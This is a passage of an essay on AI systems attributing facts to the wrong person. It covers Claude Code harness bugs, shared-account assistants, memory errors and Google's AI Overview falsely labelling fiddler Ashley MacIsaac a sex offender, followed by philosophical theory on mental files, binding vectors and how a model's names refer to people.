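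In April 2026, Anthropic gave an account of other complaints about Claude Code's quality from the same period. According to Willison's (2026) summary, the company traced them to three faults in the harness and not to the models. One fault came from a change on 26 March that should have deleted Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it went on deleting reasoning at every later turn, which left Claude with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions.

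That bug cannot have caused Dwyer's first two incidents, which happened two months earlier. It might have contributed to later ones, because a model that has lost its reasoning could be worse at recognising a decision as its own. Nobody has tested this. Anthropic does not appear to have published an explanation of the speaker confusion itself.

The best evidence would be the exact text the harness sent to the model, including the role marker above the disputed message. The software was at fault if that marker was "user", and the model was at fault if it was "assistant". Screenshots can't settle this because they show how the program displayed the conversation, which may differ from what the model received.

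### Shared assistants in homes, care settings and cars

A voice assistant in a family kitchen or a chatbot account with several users could apply one person's history to another. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on assistants designed for one user that came to involve other people. The researchers completed their search in September 2026, screened 3,470 records and identified 118 separate risks in the 58 studies they kept. One risk is that shared assistants in households, care settings and vehicles personalise their answers to the wrong person.

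The four studies cited here are mainly about designing and testing systems, rather than about real incidents. In the clearest example, a hypothetical one from Al-Ratrout and colleagues, a grandmother asks a shared voice assistant about her medication, and her grandson's earlier questions about gaming influence the answer.

The care example comes from *HARMONI* by Malécot, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), who built a memory and speaker-recognition system for robots in nursing homes. It is a scenario they wrote to show what their system should handle. The robot reminds one resident about an appointment, and a second resident interrupts to ask about their own. When the second resident then asks "Where is the appointment?", the robot has to give the location of the second resident's appointment, not the first resident's.

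The researchers tested speaker recognition on 45 videos, each showing one to four people, and not in a nursing home's daily routine. The system identified the active speaker with 89.6% accuracy. It finds profiles by the speaker's face, so a wrong identification could bring up another resident's appointments.

Twenty people aged 65 to 91 also tried the system for 15 minutes each. Its main memory problem was that it could not give exact appointment times and often used a vague word like "soon" instead. That could make someone miss an appointment, but it doesn't involve confusing two people.

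Chen and colleagues classify 94 of the 118 risks as empirical, including 17 of the 20 that concern attribution and turn-taking. "Empirical" covers benchmarks and laboratory evaluations as well as studies of real users. The researchers warn that their counts are not estimates of how common or serious the risks are in practice. They also did not systematically search industry reports or legal cases, where accounts of real incidents would be more likely to appear.

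There is good evidence that people share accounts. Song, Lee and colleagues (*Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, 2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared an account for a service such as ChatGPT or Claude, and interviewed 36 people. The average account had about three users, and 45% of respondents shared with family. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, so these figures may not hold for all users.

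The main problem reported in the interviews was a loss of privacy. Thirty of the 36 interviewees admitted to looking at other people's chats, and one mother came across her child's private feelings after a scolding. These leaks did not involve the model assigning one person's attributes to another.

Some people sharing an account took steps to keep their chats distinct. One interviewee noticed that another person on the account, a mathematician, began chats by describing himself as a university student interested in matrices. The interviewee then started giving a name and degree subject too, so that the answers would fit. Others kept their chats in separate folders. An introduction gives the model a clue to who is writing, but it might not stop the service from storing both people's details in the same memory.

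### Other people's traits in a user's stored memory

An assistant with only one user can also store a fact under the wrong person. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for recipes for their diabetic father, and it saves "has diabetes" in the user's profile. Months later, it might leave sugar out of the user's own recipes. The mistake would be hard to trace because the later conversation might not mention the father.

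Memory systems have saved a third party's trait as the user's own in benchmarks, but well-sourced cases from products in everyday use seem to be lacking. To document one, a user would need the original message, the saved note and a later answer that relied on it. With only the answer, nobody could rule out that the model had guessed or had misread something in the current chat.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the error is rare, because many users may not know where to look. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only for a single conversation, and one was unsure whether a memory function existed. Someone who believes nothing is saved after a chat has no reason to check the saved memories, or to connect an odd answer to a conversation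 from months ago.

### A musician and another person's convictions

In the best-documented case of mistaken identity, from December 2025, Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary that can appear above search results, described Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, Canada, as a sex offender. *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (Canadian Press, 2025) reports that the summary listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor. MacIsaac had none of these convictions.

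MacIsaac was due to perform for the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia on 19 December, but its council saw the summary and cancelled the concert. According to his account, quoted in Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*, the chief sent a message giving MacIsaac's "past criminal convictions" as the reason. MacIsaac also said the false information could have got him jailed at a border.

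Godin reported in the Cape Breton Post article *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* that the information was about another person, from Newfoundland. The convictions belonged to someone real, so a binding error is much more likely than pure invention. The two people presumably had similar names. The system may have merged them completely or only moved the convictions to MacIsaac. One way to find out would have been to search for the other person and see whether the summary described a fiddler.

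AI Overviews draw on web pages that Google's search engine retrieves, but the model that writes them also has knowledge stored in its weights. There are therefore at least three possible causes:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The retrieved pages did not make clear that they concerned two people | A careful human reader of the same pages would make the same mistake |
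| The model made a binding error while reading the pages | The pages clearly distinguished the two people, but the model still combined them |
| The model's weights linked MacIsaac to the convictions | The model repeats the accusation when it has no pages to read |

A retrieved page seems the most likely source of the error, given how the product works, but published reports do not confirm this. If a page is the source, Google could stop showing it or have the summary state that two people share a name. If the error instead comes from an association in the model's weights, it could persist after every misleading page had disappeared, and correcting it might require further training.

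MacIsaac has since sued Google for defamation. The lawsuit alleges damage to his reputation and career, according to *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026), a May entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is a weaker source than the newspaper reports.

The cancelled concert is the only loss these reports identify, and MacIsaac learned of the summary only because the First Nation confronted him with it. If an organiser had read the same summary and booked another musician without telling him why, he would have had nothing to report. The lawsuit may provide better evidence about the cause if it reveals Google's records of which pages the model received.

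## Philosophical theory on representing one particular person

A system could have bound each attribute to the right person, keeping Ashley MacIsaac apart from the person with the convictions, by using one tag for the first person it read about and another for the second. It might need more than that to represent MacIsaac himself, as one particular man among any who might share his name and profession. Philosophers call this *individuation*. Their most detailed account of it uses the *mental file*, a representation that refers to one individual and collects information about it.

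They developed this account to explain human thought. Applying it to binding vectors is an inference from their work, not something they propose themselves.

### How a mental file refers

François Recanati set out the best-known version of the theory in a 2012 book. Goodman (2024), in *Mental Files*, quotes its central claim that a file refers to the thing its owner stands in a certain relation to, not to the thing that best fits the information in the file. Suppose Marcus meets Dana at a noisy party and comes away thinking she is a French pilot, when she is a Belgian nurse. His file is still about Dana, because she is the person he saw and heard.

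In *Mental Files and Identity*, Recanati calls such relations "epistemically rewarding" because they let someone gain information about a thing. Examples include seeing a person and a chain of communication in which speakers pass on a name. The rival view, *descriptivism*, is that people pick out an individual through a description that fits nobody else. Recanati objects that people often don't have such a description. Someone may know only that Cicero was a famous Roman orator, which is true of other men too, and still be able to talk about Cicero.

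Files also explain how people combine facts. Cicero was also known as Tully. Someone who doesn't know this may have two files, with "is bald" in the Cicero file and "is well-read" in the Tully file. That person can't conclude that some bald man is well-read. If both facts were in one file, the conclusion would follow immediately.

Recanati and several earlier philosophers reject the idea that the thinker still relies on an unstated premise, "Cicero is Cicero", because it leads to a regress. The thinker would need another premise to establish that "Cicero" in the first premise refers to the same man as in the two beliefs, then another for that premise, and so on. At some point, a mind must treat two pieces of information as being about one thing without a premise linking them. The same should hold for a language model that combines two facts about Dana, and binding vectors are one way it might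 do this.

In 1974, Peter Strawson described people who learn that Cicero is Tully as throwing away both files and making a new one. Recanati calls this *merging* and argues that people more often *link* the two files, so information can pass between them while both continue to exist. A link is easier to undo if the identification turns out to be wrong. The two files may also depend on different relations to the person. Someone who sees a man cutting his grass and recognises him as Noam Chomsky has a file based on seeing him and a longer-lasting file on Chomsky. There is no reason for either to disappear while the man is in view.

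Recanati makes an exception for "encyclopedia entries", long-term files that collect information from any source. Each individual should have only one such entry, so merging duplicates makes sense. This differs from the merging that causes binding errors, which pools the attributes of two people.

Recanati's book also describes a file that mixes up two people. Leonardi (2013) retells the case in *Mental Files*, a review of the book. Peter has a sister, Jo, who loves playing in water. Without noticing, he moves to a planet just like Earth and meets Jo's double, who doesn't like water. He concludes that Jo has changed. Recanati holds that Peter's file now has the right relation to two people instead of one, so in this reasoning it refers to neither.

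### Filing without files

Language models don't seem to contain anything like a folder. The activations at "Alice" and "France" belong to separate tokens, and a model connects them only by matching their tags. The comparison may still hold, since some philosophers doubt that minds contain folders either.

In *Mental Filing*, Goodman and Gray argue that the theory doesn't need files. One problem with taking files literally is where to store a belief about two people, such as the belief that Alice admires Bob. It could go in Alice's file, Bob's file, or both, but if it goes in both, it is unclear whether it is one belief or two. Goodman and Gray avoid the problem by replacing files with a relation they call *coordination*. Two representations are coordinated if the thinker's mind encodes them as being about the same thing, so that the thinker can rationally combine them without a further premise.

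They illustrate this with a filing cabinet. It matters which cards share a file, but not which drawer the file is in. Swapping the contents of the top and bottom drawers would not change the facts the cabinet represents.

Feng and Steinhardt's double switch was very similar. After they switched the binding vectors of both the countries and the names, the model gave its original answers again, as if both sets of cards had moved to the other drawer together. This looks like filing by Goodman and Gray's standard.

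Clarke (2022), in *Mental Filing Systems*, replies that files do exist, because something must cause people to combine the right facts. Lucy knows that Honey is a dog and hears that Honey hates going out in the rain, so she concludes that at least one dog hates going out in the rain. For Clarke, a file is whatever in Lucy's mind ties these properties together so that she treats them as belonging to one thing. Anyone who denies that files exist would have to deny that people make such inferences or accept that nothing causes them.

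Clarke is right that the inferences need a cause, but the cause doesn't have to be a single entity with properties attached. In the models Feng and Steinhardt studied, it appears to be a match between tags at different tokens. Such a match is closer to coordination than to a container, although Clarke leaves open how a system might implement a file.

Clarke's account also sets a higher standard, under which these inferences are rational only if the thinker watches for conflicts and is ready to discard information or divide it among new files. If Marcus's file put Dana in both Lyon and Lima at the same time, he should suspect that he had mixed up two people. The binding experiments don't test whether a model would assign a second tag in such a case.

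### Object files in perception

Psychologists have a related concept, the *object file*, a temporary visual representation that stays with an object as it moves and changes. Murez, Smortchkova and Strickland (2020) review the evidence for it in *The Mental Files Theory of Singular Thought*. In one standard experiment, 8 to 12 identical circles appear on a screen and some flash. All the circles then move unpredictably for about ten seconds, and the viewer has to point out the ones that flashed. People can follow about four. Since the circles look the same, viewers must be telling them apart by their paths.

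Path can even override appearance. If a yellow square passes behind a screen and a red circle comes out the other side at the right moment, people see one object that has changed. Memory also seems to group features by object. People can remember about four colours when each belongs to a different square, and they do nearly as well with 16 features that belong to four objects.

Some philosophers, including Recanati, cite object files as evidence that mental files are real. Murez and colleagues accept that object files probably exist, but conclude that the evidence doesn't support the theory's most ambitious version, in which one kind of file underlies all thought about particular individuals. Object files track visible, solid things and don't respond to reasoning. For example, a viewer can have the impression that a ball turned into a cup behind a screen while knowing that it didn't. Tracking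 a visible object is very different from thinking about someone known only from a text, and a text-based model could do only the second.

Researchers also disagree about whether object files represent individuals. When experimenters name each target circle at the start, people can later say which circles were targets but hardly ever which one had which name. The psychologist Brian Scholl concludes that people may only be spreading their attention over several places. Murez and colleagues reply that the name could be another detail that people forget while tracking. They also point to studies in which people keep track of distinct items, such as different animals.

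### Four tests with two people

The theory implies that a model with something like mental files should be able to handle four situations. Philosophers have already discussed these situations, but the examples below are new.

| Situation | Text | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical traits | Two nurses from Lyon, both named Alice Martin, check into a hotel. | How many people named Alice Martin are at the hotel? | Two |
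| Changed traits | Dana is a nurse in Lyon and Priya is a pilot in Lima. Dana then becomes a pilot in Lima, and Priya becomes a nurse in Lyon. | What was the current pilot in Lima's previous job? | Nurse |
| Two names | Sam lives in Lyon. Dr Okafor is allergic to peanuts. Sam turns out to be Dr Okafor. | Does anyone in Lyon have a peanut allergy? | Yes |
| False information | Marcus says that Dana is a French pilot with twins. She is really a Belgian nurse with no children, but Priya is a French pilot with twins. | Whom was Marcus talking about? | Dana |

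A capable model could probably answer these four questions by reasoning in words, so a proper test would also use interventions to find which tags the model assigns to each mention of a person.

The theory allows two files to have the same contents, so a model should be able to give the two Alice Martins different tags. The closest evidence is Feng and Steinhardt's test with two Carols, which their model passed, but one Carol was from Italy and the other from Japan. Assouel and colleagues found that tags for coloured shapes became weaker when many of the shapes shared features, which shouldn't happen if tags are fully independent of traits. A test with two identically described people is also hard to run from answers alone, because any question about just one Alice has to mention something that distinguishes her. Researchers would need to examine the tags before the text gives any distinguishing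 detail.

The evidence on changed traits comes from experiments with boxes. In Oh and Demberg's experiments, a box appeared to keep its original number after a swap, and the model changed which number it looked up. Something therefore stays constant through the change, as it would with a file. But the boxes also kept their labels, so the model may have been tracking only the label. Tang and colleagues' "remove tag" is harder to reconcile with files, because removing a pill from one box could make the model forget the pill in another, whereas an update to Dana's file should not affect Marcus's.

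The closest evidence on two names for one person is that "the former" and "the latter" had the same tags as the names they stood for. But those phrases clearly referred to people already named, whereas "Sam" and "Dr Okafor" seem to be two people until the text identifies them as one. At that point the model can't change the activations at the earlier mentions, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. It would have to store the fact that they are the same person at the new sentence and use it when answering the question. If so, a model of this kind can link what it has already read about Sam and Dr Okafor but can't merge it. Researchers could test this by adding a later sentence stating that Sam is someone else after all, then checking whether the model separates the two sets of facts again.

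The false-information test checks whether a name still refers to the right person when most of the information associated with it is false. None of the binding studies from Feng and Steinhardt to Oh and Demberg seems to include this test. They also don't include strict versions of the tests for identical traits and two names, and their tests of changing facts used boxes instead of people. Other researchers may have run some of these tests without describing them as tests of binding.

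### Whether binding is individuation

One reason to treat binding as individuation is that tags don't depend on traits. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, the link to a person remained when the country changed. Recanati likewise holds that a mental file's identity doesn't depend on its contents. Another reason is that tags control the model's answers, so they are more than patterns a probe can detect.

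Two of Recanati's doctoral students, Michael Murez and Gregory Bochner, objected that his theory is circular. They argued that if a file collects whatever a person takes to be about one object, the person must already be able to think about that object, and the file explains nothing. Recanati answers that the grouping can happen before the person judges anything, through what he calls "sub-personal binding of information", so in his account individuation starts with binding.

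He gives this answer for the simplest files, which he calls *proto-files*. They hold only information that comes through one relation, such as what people learn about their own bodies by feeling them from the inside. A full concept of oneself must also hold facts from other sources, like a date of birth. More generally, a concept of an individual should be able to combine with any property the thinker can conceive of. Binding vectors work for several kinds of fact, but the weak result for short biographies leaves it unclear how general they are.

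Three findings count against this view. The weakest evidence is that models use similar tags for people, shapes and boxes. This shows only that models have no tag reserved for people, and individuals don't have to be people. Recanati's own examples include a file on Mont Blanc.

A bigger problem is that tags often follow order. Numbers can work as tags, since it doesn't matter which number a person gets. Object files also rely heavily on position, but an object's path through space is a fact about the object, while being second in a list is a fact about the text. The question is therefore whether a number stays with a person or marks a place where the text mentions someone. Zhou's results favour the second possibility, because the activations followed the position of the fact more closely than that of the name.

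A text that returns to a person after mentioning another could settle this, such as "Dana lives in Lyon. Priya lives in Lima. Dana is a nurse." If the model represents individuals, "nurse" should have the same tag as "Lyon". If "nurse" has a third tag instead, the model has recorded three places in the text and must use Dana's name to connect her two facts. It would then have trouble keeping two people named Dana apart.

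The last objection is that experiments have shown these tags only within a single context. In the next conversation, the tag that marked Dana could mark Priya, simply because Priya speaks first. A defender can reply that some mental files are temporary too. Recanati compares them to *indexicals*, words like "here" and "that man", which refer to different things on different occasions. The file for "that man" represents one particular man, even though it lasts only as long as the thinker can see or attend to him.

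This is a good answer to the complaint that tags don't last. But when someone loses sight of the man cutting his grass, the information moves to other files, such as the one on Chomsky. When a chat ends, an ordinary model's weights stay the same, so nothing carries over unless a memory system has saved it. Even then, the model would have to recognise Dana from her name or other details. Leonardi argues similarly that people recognise what a file is about from its contents, not from the file itself.

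The comparison also assumes that there is someone to refer to. The file for "that man" refers because its owner is looking at an actual man. Feng and Steinhardt chose their names at random, so the Alice they place in the capital of France is not an actual person. Experiments with invented people can show that tags keep characters apart, but not that a tag refers to anyone. A binding vector may therefore perform many of a file's functions inside the model, but it can represent a particular person only if it is connected to someone outside the model. This conclusion follows if Recanati is right about how files refer, though neither he nor Feng and Steinhardt draw it.

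### How a model's words could refer to actual people

Text could provide that connection. Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that the names in a model's output refer to the same people as when humans use them. The argument builds on Saul Kripke's causal theory of names, in which parents name a baby and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Someone later in this chain can use the name to refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about them.

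Koch illustrates this with Martha, who first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. Martha can now ask who Obama is or repeat the claim to others. When she does, she is talking about Obama even though the only thing she has heard about him is false, so she passes the false-information test.

Models learn names from text by people who belong to causal chains, in which each speaker gets a name from an earlier one. But Kripke also requires new speakers to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Fintan Mallory objects that a machine doesn't repeat names intentionally, so the causal chain back to its training text is not enough for it to refer to the person.

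Koch accepts, for the sake of argument, that models have no intentions. In Koch's view, Kripke's condition is meant to ensure that a new speaker continues the existing use of a name, and training does this by building a model that uses words as the training text does. Human speakers don't form a new intention each time they say "Obama" either. Once they have learned the name, they only need to avoid deciding to use it for something else.

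The argument works best for names like "Barack Obama", which nearly everyone uses for the same man. Thousands of people may be called Alex Smith, and the training text contains a separate chain for each. Continuing the general use of the name therefore doesn't determine which Alex Smith a model refers to. A human speaker could determine this by intending to mean the same Alex as the person they heard the name from, but Koch's model has no such intention. The context may help, but Koch's case is weakest for namesakes, who are also especially easy to mix up.

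The theories also disagree about what happens after a mix-up. Suppose that Google's system had a single record containing facts about both MacIsaac and the other person:

- Under Kripke's theory, the name "Ashley MacIsaac" in the summary still refers to the musician, because that is whom speakers have used it for. The convictions are then false statements about him, which is how MacIsaac and the First Nation understood them.
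- Gareth Evans, whose theory Koch also discusses, held that a name refers to the main source of the information that a speaker associates with it. If most of the record came from the other person, it would be about that person.
- If the record is like Peter's file on Jo, Recanati's verdict implies that it refers to neither of them.

These answers can both be right, because a printed name can refer to MacIsaac through its public use even if the record behind it is too mixed up to refer to anyone.

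Koch adds that a chatbot could pick up a name from a user, although the reference would normally be limited to that chat. This gives Dana's tag in the dinner chat the connection that the experimental tags lack. The people in the chat know Dana and use her name, and the assistant continues their use. The name refers to her whether or not the model binds her attributes correctly. If the assistant mistakenly says that Dana is allergic to shellfish, it has made a false claim about her rather than a true claim about somebody else. Koch doesn't discuss binding, but if the argument is correct, referring to a person and binding her attributes correctly are separate achievements.

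### Names that a model invents

An inherited name depends on an earlier use of that name. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald ask what happens when a model invents a new name. They first defend the view that models pass on human knowledge much as a library does, without beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. A photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because it is causally connected to what the biographer wrote, and a model's words could refer in a similar way. If the wind blew the same words into the sand by chance, they would mean nothing because they would lack that connection.

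They then asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for the person and describe them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but GPT-4 can't have inherited that reference from its training text, because nobody there had used the name for him. In a second example, a model draws a picture with text characters and names its parts, which did not exist until it drew them.

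If the model has no intentions, the new name might get its reference from someone else's. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities and find a problem with each:

| Whose intentions might explain the reference | Objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers during training | Models without this training also write text that seems meaningful. |
| The model's creators | Another team could build the same model just to measure the probabilities of sentences. |
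| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt by chance, and the name would still seem to refer. |
| The reader | People could also learn about the next day's weather from a frog that croaks something like "rain" only on nights before rain, but the croak would not be a word. |

Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader's intentions the most promising of the four. Their preferred answer draws on *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in a wide range of situations and is easy to use. If attributing intentions to a model explains its behaviour this well, the model can intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, just as a person could. They take the problem of new names as some evidence that models have such intentions,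 but they don't think having them requires consciousness.

Their objection to appealing to the user's intentions relies on a judgment about an unusual case, and some readers may not share it. A model will usually make up names for actual people in response to someone's request. Suppose Priya asks for a seating plan that covers everyone, and the assistant labels Marcus's unnamed brother "Guest 4". Marcus's message connects the label to an actual man. That connection and Priya's request might be enough for the label to refer to him, without the model intending anything.

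One could also deny that such names refer at all, an option with which Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy. This is fairly easy to accept for "Marion Starlight", which readers can treat as a riddle. It is harder to accept for "Guest 4", because a cook who reads "no shellfish for Guest 4" will take it to be about someone coming to dinner.

Interpretationism doesn't require any particular mechanism inside the model, so a model could have intentions without binding vectors. Binding errors could still matter, because Lederman and Mahowald accept that beliefs stop explaining a system's behaviour well if its answers are too inconsistent. If the assistant identified Guest 4 as Marcus's brother in one answer and as Dana in the next, there would be less reason to think it intended to refer to either of them.
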